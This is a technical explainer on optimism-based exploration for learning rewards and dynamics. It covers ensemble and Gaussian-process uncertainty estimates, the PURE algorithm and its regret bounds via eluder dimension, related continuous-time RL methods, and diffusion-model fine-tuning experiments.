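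With a bootstrapped ensemble, the developer doesn't have to choose features. The developer draws M new datasets from the labelled data, each the same size as the original and drawn with replacement, so some labels appear several times and others not at all. The developer then trains a separate network on each dataset. The networks agree where the labels determine the reward and tend to differ elsewhere. The developer can use the spread of the predictions as a bonus or, as Uehara and colleagues do, take the highest of the M predictions as the optimistic reward. Each network is one function that fits the data reasonably well, so the highest prediction roughly approximates the maximum over the whole confidence set.

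The highest prediction in an ensemble can be a poor substitute for an upper confidence bound when labels are few. Suppose the four labels for design C were 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Their mean is still 0.45, but no resampled dataset can have a mean above 0.7, so if the designs are unrelated, even an infinite ensemble's highest prediction would be below the true value of 0.80. The amount of optimism also depends on the ensemble size M, because the highest of 20 predictions is typically further above the average than the highest of five.

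The most serious problem is an error that all the networks share. The error of network j on a sample x can be written as b(x) + eⱼ(x), where b is common to all the networks and eⱼ differs between them. The spread of the predictions reflects only eⱼ, so training more networks gives a more accurate estimate of that spread but no information about b. Shared errors are likely because the networks usually have the same design, start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same labels. In Gao and colleagues' example of answer length, longer answers would be better in every resampled dataset too, so every network may learn to reward length, and all of them would then predict a very high reward for a very long answer.

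New labels can correct an overestimate shared by every network in the ensemble, as they do under greedy refitting. But if every network predicts too low a reward for a type of sample, even the highest prediction is low, so the optimistic learner never tries it.

Gaussian processes instead start from a kernel, a rule that specifies how strongly the rewards of any two samples are related. Combining the kernel with the labels gives a mean and a standard deviation for the reward of every sample, and the upper confidence bound is the mean plus √β standard deviations. The linear bonus is a special case. For a fixed kernel and noise level, the standard deviation depends only on which samples have labels, not on the values of those labels, so surprising labels move the mean without widening the interval. If the kernel treats two samples as similar when their rewards are unrelated, the intervals will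 be too narrow. This is a particular risk for images, because pictures with similar pixels can differ greatly in quality. Exact calculations also become slow with many labels, since the time they take grows with the cube of the number of labels.

An epistemic network is a single model designed to provide the benefits of an ensemble. It takes a random vector along with the sample, and its prediction for a given sample varies with the vector. Training pushes these predictions to agree on labelled samples, while a fixed random component keeps them different elsewhere. The spread of predictions over many random vectors serves as the uncertainty. This takes much less compute than training dozens of large networks, but the spread away from the labelled samples depends on the size and design of the random component. The predictions also usually rely on the same features, so they can share errors,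 as those of an ensemble can.

### How well do the estimates match reality?

In *RewardUQ* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich compared four ways of estimating the uncertainty of reward models for text. All four learn from comparisons and produce an interval for the reward of each answer.

- An ensemble of 20 small networks reads the features of a frozen language model.
- An ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, modifies all the layers of the language model.
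- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the final features of one fine-tuned model, 20 times over, and measures how much the reward varies.
- A Bayesian linear head uses frozen features and the bonus √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), with Σ built from the feature differences between compared answers.

The researchers trained these on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but the researchers used adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion.

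Comparisons, unlike numerical labels, reveal only differences in reward, so each network in an ensemble can add its own constant to every answer's reward without fitting the data any worse. The networks can then seem to disagree widely even when they rank all answers identically. *RewardUQ* includes a penalty that keeps the rewards centred on zero, and notes that others often overlook this step.

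They measured calibration in two ways. Each model predicts the probability that people prefer the first of two answers, and the expected calibration error compares these predictions with what people chose. Among pairs with a predicted probability of about 70%, people should prefer the first answer about 70% of the time. The expected bound calibration error compares the ends of the interval with people's choices in the same way, but counts only violations, such as an actual frequency above the upper bound.

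The first error mostly stayed below 0.10 and the second below 0.04. These are good results, but the researchers had used calibration on one of the datasets to select each method's settings. The bound error also gives a perfect score to an interval so wide that it rules out nothing, so they ranked the methods with a further score that rewards models for confident correct predictions and penalises them for confident wrong ones. A model counts as confident about a pair when the reward intervals of the two answers don't overlap.

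The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one of the three datasets. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The ensemble of small networks became much worse calibrated with the largest generic model.

These tests used a fixed collection of answers. An optimistic learner searches for the sample with the highest upper bound, which may be unlike anything in the collection. Intervals that are right on average can still be wrong for that sample. The researchers did not use the estimates to fine-tune a language model, so the ranking doesn't show which method would explore best.

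The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Some reward models started from Qwen 3, a family of general-purpose language models, and others from versions of Qwen 3 that another team had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The two methods with frozen features gained the most from starting with the specialised versions. When they started from the general-purpose models, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which adjust the language model itself. This is consistent with the weakness of last-layer features, since neither the prediction nor the bonus can use a distinction that the features leave out.

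The researchers conclude that most earlier studies, which started with generic models, could have done better with a specialised one. This advice is practical for judging how helpful text is, because large collections of comparisons exist. A laboratory with 2,000 measurements of a new protein has no specialised model to start from, so uncertainty estimates are likely to be least reliable in fields with the fewest labels.

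## How do confidence sets for dynamics and reward together pick a policy?

The learner in the last section chose single samples and was uncertain only about their rewards. A policy acts step by step, and developers don't always know the dynamics, meaning what each action will lead to. The same motor command moves a robot arm further when there is less friction, and a chatbot's question can get very different replies. An optimistic learner can handle both kinds of uncertainty in the same way. It keeps one confidence set for the dynamics and another for the reward, and tries the policy that would be best under the most favourable combination of dynamics and reward in those sets.

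Zhao and colleagues, whose reward set appeared in the last section, use confidence sets for both dynamics and reward to pick a policy in their algorithm PURE (Policy Update and Rolling-out Efficient).

### The unknown process

PURE deals with a state x(t) that follows

dx = f\*(x, u) dt + g\*(x, u) dw, with u = π(x) and x(0) drawn from q.

This is the diffusion model equation from the first section, with a control u added. At each moment, the policy π sets u based on the current state. The drift is now called f\*, and g\* sets the amount of noise.

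Each run lasts from time 0 to time T and earns reward continuously, at a rate b\*(x, u) between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected total reward:

R(π, q, f\*, b\*) = E[∫₀ᵀ b\*(x(t), u(t)) dt].

The learner knows g\* but not f\* or b\*, and it may choose the starting distribution q as well as the policy. This makes the problem harder than fine-tuning a diffusion model, where developers know the dynamics.

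In each round the learner runs one policy and takes one measurement, at a time drawn uniformly between 0 and T. The measurement consists of the state x, the control u, a noisy reward r and a noisy reading y of the drift. No instrument reads the drift directly, so the learner records the state twice, a short interval Δ apart, and computes

y = (x(t + Δ) − x(t)) / Δ.

Brownian motion adds noise of size g\*√Δ to the difference between the two states. Dividing by Δ turns this into noise of size g\*/√Δ in y. With g\* = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 when Δ = 0.01 and 10 when Δ = 0.0001. A longer interval reduces the noise, but the drift may change before the interval ends.

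PURE uses these measurements to build two confidence sets with the least-squares rule from the last section. The set Fₙ contains candidate drifts from a class F, with allowance β_F, and the set Rₙ contains candidate rewards from a class R, with allowance β_R.

### One round of PURE

A round has four steps:

1. Find the policy πₙ, starting distribution qₙ, drift fₙ in Fₙ and reward function bₙ in Rₙ that together give the highest value R(π, q, f, b).
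2. Run πₙ from a start drawn from qₙ in the real system, where the true drift f\* applies.
3. Take one measurement at a random time.
4. Add it to the data and recompute both sets.

After N rounds, PURE returns one of the N pairs of policy and starting distribution, picked at random.

A cart on a track illustrates the joint search in step 1. The cart starts at position 0, runs for one second and earns reward at a rate equal to its position. A policy is a choice between two motor settings, A and B, each of which gives a constant average speed v. Random jolts make the speed readings noisy. The average position at time t is vt, so the expected total reward is v/2. Suppose the developer knows the reward function exactly and β_F = 1.44. After n readings of a setting's speed, the plausible speeds are those within √(1.44/n) of the mean reading.

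| Setting | Readings | Mean speed | Plausible speeds | Reward at mean speed | Reward at highest plausible speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| B | 4 | 0.20 | −0.40 to 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

A learner that is optimistic only about the reward plans with the mean speeds. Because the reward function is known, it adds no bonus and chooses A every time, so it never finds out whether B is actually faster. PURE compares 0.40 with 0.31 and tries B.

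If B's true speed is 0.7, seven more readings at that speed raise its mean to 0.52, and B becomes the better choice even without optimism. If its true speed is 0.1, three more readings at that speed lower its highest plausible speed to 0.61, and PURE goes back to A. More readings correct a poor guess about the dynamics, just as they corrected a poor guess about a protein's brightness in the last section.

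Joint optimism also avoids uncertain settings when even their best plausible outcome is poor. Suppose a third setting has plausible speeds between −0.9 and −0.1. This range is wide, but even the best case loses reward, so PURE doesn't choose that setting.

The two kinds of uncertainty can also interact. Suppose nobody has measured the reward beyond position 0.6. At its mean speed, setting B would never take the cart that far, so a reward bonus calculated along the predicted path would miss that region. The joint search includes the case where the cart is fast and the reward beyond 0.6 is high.

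### What Zhao and colleagues prove

The main theorem assumes that the true functions belong to the classes F and R, and that all the functions involved are smooth. With probability at least 1 − δ, both true functions then stay in their confidence sets in every round, and the value of PURE's output falls short of the best possible value by at most a constant times

[T √(d_R β_R) + L T^(3/2) e^(KT/2) √(d_F β_F)] × √(log N / N).

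The numbers d_R and d_F are the eluder dimensions of the reward and drift classes, explained below. L and K depend on how smooth the functions are. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can change per unit change in its input. Writing L_b, L_f, L_g and L_π for the Lipschitz constants of the reward, drift, noise level and policy,

L = L_b(1 + L_π) and K = 1 + (1 + L_π)²(L_g² + 2L_f²).

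If we treat T, the smoothness constants and both allowances as fixed, and ignore logarithms, the shortfall is of order √(d_R + d_F)/√N, so halving it takes four times as many measurements.

### The eluder dimension

The allowances β_R and β_F reflect how easily a class of functions can fit noise. The eluder dimension measures how often a function that fits all the data so far can still be badly wrong on a new input.

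Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, define it with a tolerance ε. Take any two functions in the class that nearly agree on the points measured so far, meaning that their squared differences there add up to at most ε². If every such pair also agrees to within ε at a new point, the old data already settle the value at that point. Otherwise the point is independent of the earlier ones and can still bring a surprise. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence in which every point is independent of those before it. (The full definition allows the whole sequence to use one tolerance larger than ε.)

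For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is close to d. With d = 3 and zero tolerance, if we know the function's value at the feature vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), we can work out its value at (2, 5, 0) but not at (0, 0, 1). Once we also know its value at (0, 0, 1), we can work out all the others, because every vector is a combination of these three. A nonzero tolerance leaves a little uncertainty in each direction, which adds a logarithmic factor. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh list the eluder dimension of a linear bandit as d up to logarithms. For functions that are quadratic in p features, Osband and Van Roy prove a bound of about p².

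Some function classes are easy to predict but hard to explore. In the last section's example, only one of n points has a reward, so predicting 0 everywhere is wrong at just that point. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of this class, a standard measure of how much data ordinary prediction needs, is only 1, but *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* gives its eluder dimension as n.

Zhao and colleagues use a version for policies, in which each entry in the sequence is the distribution of states and controls that a policy visits at a random time. A surprise occurs when some function has a small average squared error under all the earlier policies but a large one under the new policy.

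For linear functions whose weights and features have length at most 1, they bound this dimension by a constant times d² log(1 + 1/ε²). The d² appears because the squared error of a linear function depends on the d² products of pairs of features. Since β_R grows roughly like d for a linear reward, the reward term in the theorem is of order d^1.5/√N. Linear bandit algorithms achieve d/√N, so the theorem's bound is looser by a factor of √d, but it covers more kinds of function.

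The guarantee formally covers neural networks too, but Zhao and colleagues calculate the dimensions d_R and d_F only for linear classes. For a large network, either dimension could be so big that the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

### Why the shortfall shrinks

The proof starts like the one for bandits. If f\* and b\* are in their sets, the best policy π\* and starting distribution q\*, paired with the true functions, form one of the combinations that the joint search considers. So

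R(π\*, q\*, f\*, b\*) ≤ R(πₙ, qₙ, fₙ, bₙ).

Subtracting the true value of πₙ from both sides shows that the regret in round n is at most

R(πₙ, qₙ, fₙ, bₙ) − R(πₙ, qₙ, f\*, b\*).

The unknown best policy no longer appears, leaving only the amount by which the learner overestimated the policy it ran. The learner's measurements come from that same policy.

Write x for the real path and x̂ for the path the learner expected under fₙ. Let both start from the same point and receive the same random noise. Leaving the controls out of the notation, we can split the overestimate in two by adding and subtracting the reward that bₙ assigns to the real path:

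E ∫ [bₙ(x̂) − bₙ(x)] dt + E ∫ [bₙ(x) − b\*(x)] dt.

The integral on the right is the reward error, which comes from inaccuracies in bₙ at the states the policy actually visits. If Bₙ is the mean squared error of bₙ at a random time on the real path, the integral is at most T√Bₙ.

The integral on the left is the drift error, which arises because the policy ends up somewhere other than expected. It is at most L times the average distance between the two paths, added up over the run.

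To bound that distance, let D(t) be the average squared distance between x̂ and x at time t. Using Itô's lemma, the chain rule for random processes, Zhao and colleagues show that

dD/dt ≤ K·D + 2 E|fₙ(x) − f\*(x)|².

The last term is the new error that enters because fₙ is wrong at the real state. The term K·D arises because, once the paths have separated, even the same drift function can push them in different directions. Grönwall's inequality then gives

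D(t) ≤ 2e^(Kt) ∫₀ᵗ E|fₙ(x) − f\*(x)|² ds.

This works like debt with compound interest. New errors are the borrowing, and K is the interest rate.

For instance, suppose the learner misjudges a speed by a constant 0.01, and each unit of error in position adds another unit of error in speed. The position is then off by 0.017 after one second, 1.5 after five seconds and 220 after ten.

Putting the two parts together, with Aₙ for the mean squared drift error at a random time on the real path, the regret in round n is at most

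LT √(2T e^(KT) Aₙ) + T √Bₙ.

We still need to show that Aₙ and Bₙ are usually small. Because fₙ belongs to the confidence set, it fits the earlier measurements well, so its average error under the earlier policies must be small. Aₙ can still be large if policy n exposes errors that the earlier policies didn't, but the eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. The sum of the Aₙ is at most a constant times d_F β_F log N, and the same bound holds for the Bₙ with d_R β_R in place of d_F β_F. The average of √Aₙ can't exceed the square root of the average of Aₙ, which gives the rate of 1/√N.

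Because Aₙ is an average over the whole run, a reading at a uniformly random time is an unbiased sample of it. One reading per run is therefore enough for the proof, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes poor use of each run and also analyse versions that take several readings.

### Earlier methods and their experiments

The linear bandits of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had no dynamics to learn. Osband and Van Roy extended the theory to decisions in discrete time steps, with separate function classes for rewards and transitions. Their regret bound also has a reward part and a transition part, and the latter includes a factor for how strongly future value depends on the current state. This factor plays the same role as L and e^(KT/2) in the theorem for PURE.

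The closest predecessor to PURE in continuous time is OCoRL, from *Efficient Exploration in Continuous-time Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Treven, Hübotter and colleagues, 2023). OCoRL also searches jointly over policies and plausible drifts, but it assumes that the reward is known (stated as a cost to minimise) and that the system has no random noise. It also needs a model with reliable error bars for the drift, such as a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel. PURE learns both the drift and the reward, and builds its confidence sets directly from squared errors.

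Treven and colleagues tested OCoRL on nine simulated systems, including a cancer treatment model, a bicycle and two quadrotors. After a few tens of runs, OCoRL came close to the lowest objective value achievable with full knowledge of the dynamics. On the cart-pole task, where a pole is hinged to a moving cart, it reached 17.52, compared with a best possible value of 17.49.

These results came from a version that takes readings where the drift is most uncertain. Evenly spaced readings usually did nearly as well, but on the Furuta pendulum their average cost was 315 instead of about 24. The pendulum result is a reason for some caution about PURE's random times, which the proof supports only on average over many runs.

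To test whether optimism about the dynamics helps, Treven and colleagues compared OCoRL with a greedy planner that uses only the mean estimate of the drift. OCoRL reduced the cost faster and reached a better final result under every measurement schedule, but they ran this comparison only on a simple pendulum.

*Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (Iten, Treven and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence with a simpler method, COMBRL. It plans with a single plausible drift, in practice the mean estimate, and maximises the reward plus λ times the drift's uncertainty along the path. In tests with Gaussian processes, COMBRL matched or beat OCoRL, which needed about three times as much computing time. With neural networks, it improved most over greedy planning in tasks where reward is rare or the controls are weak, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill.

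COMBRL is less selective than joint optimism because it gives a bonus for uncertainty whether or not that uncertainty could lead to more reward. With a large enough λ, it would try the third motor setting, which always loses reward. Iten and colleagues found that a large λ can hurt performance on the task at hand. But when they ignored the reward and explored only for information, the resulting drift model did best on new tasks in all seven environments.

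### Feedback that depends on the whole history

A 2024 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* by Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, brings joint confidence sets closer to language models. A person may become confused or amused while reading a model's answer, which affects the score they give. The learner sees only the text and the feedback, so the reward can depend on everything written so far.

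Their algorithm, POR-UCRL, keeps a confidence set for transitions, based on how often each one has occurred, and another for reward functions that depend on the history. It then chooses the policy with the highest value under any combination of the two. With S states, A actions per state, H steps per conversation and feedback at p of those steps, the total regret after T conversations is of order

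(p S √(HA) + Σ √(d_E d_C)) √T,

ignoring logarithms. The sum runs over the p steps with feedback. For each one, d_E is the eluder dimension of the possible reward functions, and d_C is the logarithm of their covering number.

The transition part, pS√(HA), grows slowly with the number of steps, H. It would grow exponentially with H if the algorithm treated every possible history as a separate state. It also doesn't contain a factor like e^(KT/2), because with a finite set of states and bounded rewards, a wrong prediction about the next state can reduce the total reward by no more than the reward still to come.

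The reward part can still be very large. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a combination lock with H digits and A options for each. The lock clicks when all the digits so far are correct, though sometimes too faintly to hear. A person would listen for each click before moving to the next digit. With six digits and ten options for each, that takes at most 60 tries if every click is audible. But the eluder dimension for the last digit is at least 10⁶, because POR-UCRL learns a separate reward function for each digit and doesn't use clicks on early digits to narrow down the later digits.

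If the lock clicks only after the last digit, every algorithm's regret grows at least like √(A^H T). Feedback on intermediate steps can therefore help a lot, but only if the algorithm can use the connection between one step and the next.

### Long runs

In the theorem for PURE, the factor e^(KT/2) multiplies the drift term. K is at least 1, and it is 9 if the Lipschitz constants of the drift and the policy are both 1 and the noise level is constant. The factor is then about 90 for T = 1 and 8,100 for T = 2. The number of measurements needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of this factor, so the factor multiplies that number by about 8,100 for T = 1 and 66 million for T = 2. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not be useful for long runs.

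If the noise level varies with the state, K may be even larger. The full proof multiplies L_g² by the dimension of the state, a factor that the theorem statement leaves out.

The exponential factor is a worst case. In the example of compounding errors above, each unit of error in position added a unit of error in speed. If each unit instead reduced the speed error by a unit, as when a spring pulls an object back towards its intended path, the position would never be off by more than 0.01. Both systems have the same Lipschitz constant, so Grönwall's inequality gives the same bound for both.

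Croissant, Abeille and Bouchard (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in near-continuous time for continuous state-action spaces*, assume the favourable case, in which any two copies of the system under the same control move closer together over time. Their optimistic algorithm, which also relies on the eluder dimension, learns from a single long run. Its regret grows like √T, plus an error that vanishes as the interactions become more frequent. As with OCoRL, the learner already knows the reward function.

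In a later paper, *Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with PURE's, avoid the exponential factor without that assumption. Their algorithm keeps the drift and noise functions that give the observed states a high probability. Their analysis uses the variance of the total reward instead of the distance between two paths, and the regret bound depends on T only logarithmically. But they assume that the reward function is known and that the total reward of a run is at most 1, and they leave learning rewards and dynamics jointly to future work. Their eluder dimension also covers the full distribution of future states, so some of the difficulty of long runs may reappear there.

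### The joint search and the measurements

PURE's proof assumes that a computer can find the best combination of policy, starting distribution, drift and reward function in every round. Zhao and colleagues note that if the learner can calculate values only to within an error of ℓ, the guarantee weakens by a term of about that size. This result doesn't help if the search gets stuck on a combination far from the best.

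Osband and Van Roy call an optimistic version of their own algorithm computationally intractable, even with a good approximate planner. Treven and colleagues assume in their proof that the optimistic planning problem is solved exactly, but they use an approximation in their experiments. The approximation adds controls that let the planner choose the drift, within its error bars, as well as the actions. Iten and colleagues point out that this requires one extra control for every dimension of the state, which becomes impractical when the state is an image.

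Drift readings are another practical obstacle because each requires two observations of the state separated by a precise interval Δ, which may be impossible when sensors are slow or unsynchronized. Zhao and colleagues don't quantify the error from treating the drift as constant during the interval. Shortening the interval reduces this error but increases the noise. Because β_F is proportional to the variance of the noise, halving Δ doubles β_F and makes the drift term about 1.4 times as large. The maximum-likelihood algorithm needs only the states, not drift readings.

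The assumption that F and R contain the true functions is also hard to check. If they don't, the confidence sets won't contain the true functions either, however much data is collected. A wrong smoothness assumption can cause a similar problem. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-Time Episodic MDPs with Poisson Decision Epochs* (2026) uses a smoothness constant to set the width of its confidence sets. Overestimating the constant by a factor of c weakens the guarantee by a factor of only the cube root of c, but underestimating it may leave the truth outside the sets.

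### The policy that PURE returns

The theorem applies to a policy drawn at random from all N that PURE tried. The proof bounds the average regret of these N policies, which is also the expected regret of a random draw. A single draw can be much worse, but the chance that its regret is more than ten times the average is at most 10%.

The theorem doesn't cover the policy with the highest estimated value or the last policy, which are the ones developers would normally prefer. PURE may have run the last policy as an experiment because its consequences were uncertain.

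PURE also has no KL penalty, so nothing keeps it close to the reference model. Outputs that the reference model rarely produces have few labels, so their reward is especially uncertain, and an optimistic learner favors them. An image generator could spend many rounds producing patterns that any person would immediately reject, until it had collected enough labels to rule them out.

Developers could allow only policies and starting distributions close to the reference model. The theorem would then compare PURE's output with the best policy in that smaller class. Uehara and colleagues instead keep the KL penalty in the objective.

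## What changes when the model's sampling process is already known?

PURE learns the dynamics because it is meant for systems whose response to an action isn't known in advance. Ordinary fine-tuning is easier because the developers who fine-tune a diffusion or language model also run it, so they know exactly how each step changes the state. A language model appends the chosen token to the text. A diffusion model's drift comes from a large neural network, but the developers can compute the network's output for any state.

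In PURE's notation, we can let the control u be the fine-tuned network's drift, so that f\*(x, u) = u. Since f\* is then known, the confidence set for the dynamics shrinks to a single point. Zhao and colleagues treat the dynamics as fixed and known in their diffusion experiment, so a measurement consists only of the state, the control and the reward.

This removes the worst part of PURE's guarantee. With known dynamics, the drift error is zero, and the shortfall of the returned policy is at most a constant times

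T √(d_R β_R) × √(log N / N).

When the sampling process is already known, the factor that grew exponentially with the length of the run disappears. Developers also no longer need drift readings, which are noisy and must be precisely timed.

The joint search also becomes simpler, because it covers only policies, starting distributions and reward functions. The only thing left to learn is how the label source would score the results.

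### When the model acts on something else

The dynamics become unknown again when a model's output affects something outside the model and the response affects what the model does next. For example, a vision-language-action policy takes camera images and an instruction and generates movements for a robot, often by a process similar to diffusion. Its developers know every step that produces a movement, but not whether a cup will tip over when the gripper touches it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when a language model uses tools or holds a dialogue, the effects of its actions are also typically unknown, and may be random or irreversible.

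Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, show where the dynamics enter the mathematics. They study language models that solve a problem over several turns, receiving a message from outside after each one. The closed-form solution from the first section carries over to each turn:

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α).

Here s is the history so far, a is the model's next message, and Q(s, a) is the expected value of continuing after that message. Q averages over all possible responses to the message, so computing it requires knowing the dynamics.

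If the model writes code and an interpreter runs it, there is only one possible result to average over, because the history determines it. A human user might reply in many ways, so a conversation's score depends partly on luck, which at each turn is the difference between the value after the actual reply and the value expected before it. Xiong and colleagues prove that the simple form of direct preference optimisation, a popular training rule, extends to several turns only if this difference is zero. Otherwise the rule rewards or penalises the model for the user's replies.

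"Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning" gives a theory for the hard case, in which both the environment's replies and the reward are unknown, and uses a second policy to explore what the data leave uncertain. Its experiments cover the easy case, in which models solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, and they explore with heuristics such as collecting answers from different training checkpoints. A Gemma model with 7 billion parameters improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but this doesn't test optimism about the environment's replies.

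Other researchers fit a model of the environment without exploring its uncertainty. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained language models to do machine-learning research. Running each solution's code in a separate sandbox to test it took most of the training time, so they used another language model to predict the outcome and ran the code for only about 10% of the groups of solutions.

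These real results corrected the predictions in two ways. A rising curve, refitted at every step, reduced bias by mapping predicted scores to real ones. Solutions with real scores also counted for more in training when the predictions were noisier. Training was three to four times faster and produced better models than the standard method did.

Yang and colleagues correct a best guess, much as greedy refitting does. Their correction curve gives the same corrected score to any two solutions with the same predicted score, so it can't fix the error when the predictor underrates one particular type of solution. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes an even greedier version, which obtains real outcomes for only a few top-rated proposals, so an underrated one can go untested, as design C did.

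No published experiment appears to have kept confidence sets for both dynamics and reward while fine-tuning a large generative model. The evidence that optimism about dynamics works at scale comes from robots and video games.

### Optimism about learned dynamics at scale

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, use the same idea as COMBRL from the last section, but in discrete time steps. The two teams overlap. SOMBRL chooses the policy that maximises

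E[Σ r(xₜ, uₜ) + λ σ(xₜ, uₜ)],

where the states follow the mean prediction of a fitted dynamics model and σ measures the uncertainty of that prediction. The reward function r is known.

The bonus makes this rule optimistic. Sukhija and colleagues prove that, under their smoothness assumptions and with a large enough λ, the error in the predicted total reward is at most λ times the total uncertainty along the planned path. Adding that amount to the prediction therefore gives an upper bound on the policy's true value.

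SOMBRL also takes much less computation than searching over all plausible dynamics, which usually requires an extra control for every dimension of the state. For a simulated humanoid with 67 state dimensions and 21 controls, the search would require 88 controls, while SOMBRL requires only the original 21. On a pendulum task, SOMBRL learned a better policy than a method that searches the dynamics set, and took 30 minutes of computing instead of 90.

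The gains over greedy planning were largest when reward was rare or actions were costly:

- **Rare rewards in simulation.** SOMBRL solved versions of MountainCar and CartPole on which the greedy methods failed.
- **Learning from images.** Added to Dreamer, a method that plans with a learned model of the environment, SOMBRL's bonus made little difference on most tasks. It did help on Venture, an Atari game in which Dreamer alone never scored.
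- **Costly actions.** When large actions carried a penalty, Dreamer alone failed on two tasks that it could solve with the bonus.
- **A real car.** A radio-controlled car learned to drift into a parking position within 20 runs. The greedy version succeeded in only one of five attempts, and in the others the car learned to stay where it was.

The greedy and optimistic versions did about equally well in a simulation of the car with frequent rewards. On two other tasks, Dreamer learned faster without the bonus, probably because λ was too high. So it is risky to expect similar gains from optimism in image fine-tuning, where an aesthetic scorer gives every picture an informative score.

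SOMBRL also depends on its uncertainty estimates, which in the larger experiments come from disagreement within an ensemble. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports that existing uncertainty estimates for learned environment models stay low in situations missing from the model's training data. A bonus based on such an estimate would be small where exploration is most useful.

Under greedy refitting, a dynamics model fitted to one policy's data can stay wrong about other policies. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) address this by making the dynamics model itself optimistic, which avoids the need for uncertainty estimates.

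Their remedy comes from a 1982 method for control problems. Instead of choosing the dynamics p that fit the data best, it maximises

α(t) × (value of the best policy under p) + (average log-likelihood of the data under p).

The first term favours dynamics that would allow high rewards. Its weight α(t) shrinks as data accumulate, but slowly enough that t × α(t) keeps growing. (This α is not the weight on the KL penalty.) Mete and colleagues approximate this objective by adding a term to Dreamer's training loss. On the Atari100K games, the average score rose from 97% to 153% of human performance. As with SOMBRL, the experiments used agents learning to play games or control simulated bodies, not pretrained generative models.

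### Updating the policy less often

PURE's two remaining ideas save computing time, whether or not the dynamics are known. The basic version repeats its search for the best policy after every measurement. A variant called LowSwitch keeps the current policy until the functions behind it stop fitting the data. After each measurement, it compares the loss of the current reward function bₙ with that of the best fit, and repeats the search only if

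L(bₙ) ≥ L(best fit) + 5β_R.

It applies the same test to the drift.

The three protein designs from the earlier sections show the effect. With β = 1, the laboratory starts with design B because the most favourable plausible function gives it a reward of 1.20. If new labels for B average 0.50, the loss of that function exceeds the best fit's by

(2 + 0.7k)² / (4 + k)

after k new labels. This passes 5 at k = 9, so the laboratory makes nine copies of B before it reconsiders and switches to C. It then stays with C for the rest of the 100 labels. Its regret is 2.7, compared with 2.1 when it reconsidered after every label, but it changes its choice only once.

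Why can't updates happen often? When PURE selects a reward function, its loss is at most β_R above the best fit's. By the next update the gap has grown to 5β_R, so the new measurements must have contradicted the function strongly. After allowing for noise, its squared errors on those measurements must add up to at least β_R. The eluder dimension limits the total of such errors over all N measurements to a constant times d_R β_R log N. Dividing the total by β_R leaves at most a constant times d_R log N updates. Adding the updates for the drift gives

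number of updates ≤ constant × (d_F + d_R) log N.

The guarantee on the final policy stays the same apart from a constant factor. LowSwitch helps most when updating a policy takes a lot of compute, as it does for a large diffusion model. But it still has to refit the learned reward to the enlarged dataset after every measurement, which means retraining if the reward is a neural network.

### Taking more readings from each rollout

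A second variant of PURE, LowRollout, takes m measurements per rollout instead of one, so N measurements need only N/m rollouts. The drawback is that measurements from the same rollout tend to resemble one another. With the dimensions and allowances held fixed, and without logarithms, the shortfall is of order

√C / √N + m / N.

The number C measures how dependent the measurements are. A wrong reward function has one average squared error at a random time in a fresh rollout and another at the next measurement, given the earlier ones in the same rollout. C is the largest possible ratio of the first to the second, over all wrong functions, including wrong drifts. It is 1 if every measurement is as informative as one from a fresh rollout. It is large if the earlier measurements almost determine the next one, because a function can then be right at that measurement but wrong elsewhere.

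Zhao and colleagues calculate a limit for one simple system, in which random jolts push a state away from zero and a force pulls it back at a rate of at least u_min. With evenly spaced measurements,

C ≤ 1 + m / (2T u_min).

For T = 10 and u_min = 1, taking 20 measurements per rollout keeps C at or below 2. The main term then grows by a factor of at most 1.4, while the number of rollouts falls by a factor of 20. With a weaker pull, successive states would be more alike, so fewer measurements per rollout would be useful.

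LowRollout reduces the number of rollouts but not the number of labels. It is useful when generating samples takes most of the time, but less so when people or laboratories supply the labels.

### The diffusion experiment

Zhao and colleagues compared LowRollout with SEIKO, the optimistic method of Uehara and colleagues (explained in the next section), by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1.5 for aesthetic score. Each method received 19,200 scores from the LAION predictor and updated the diffusion model four times, after batches of 1,280, 2,560, 5,120 and 10,240 scores. With m = 4, LowRollout needed 4,800 rollouts instead of 19,200. Over five random seeds, it reached aesthetic scores comparable to SEIKO's in about half the training time.

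The extra scores come from intermediate steps of the rollout, when the images are still partly noise. A program can score such an image, but a person would struggle to judge its beauty, and a laboratory can't measure a half-generated protein. So the speed-up may not apply when the labels come from people or laboratories.

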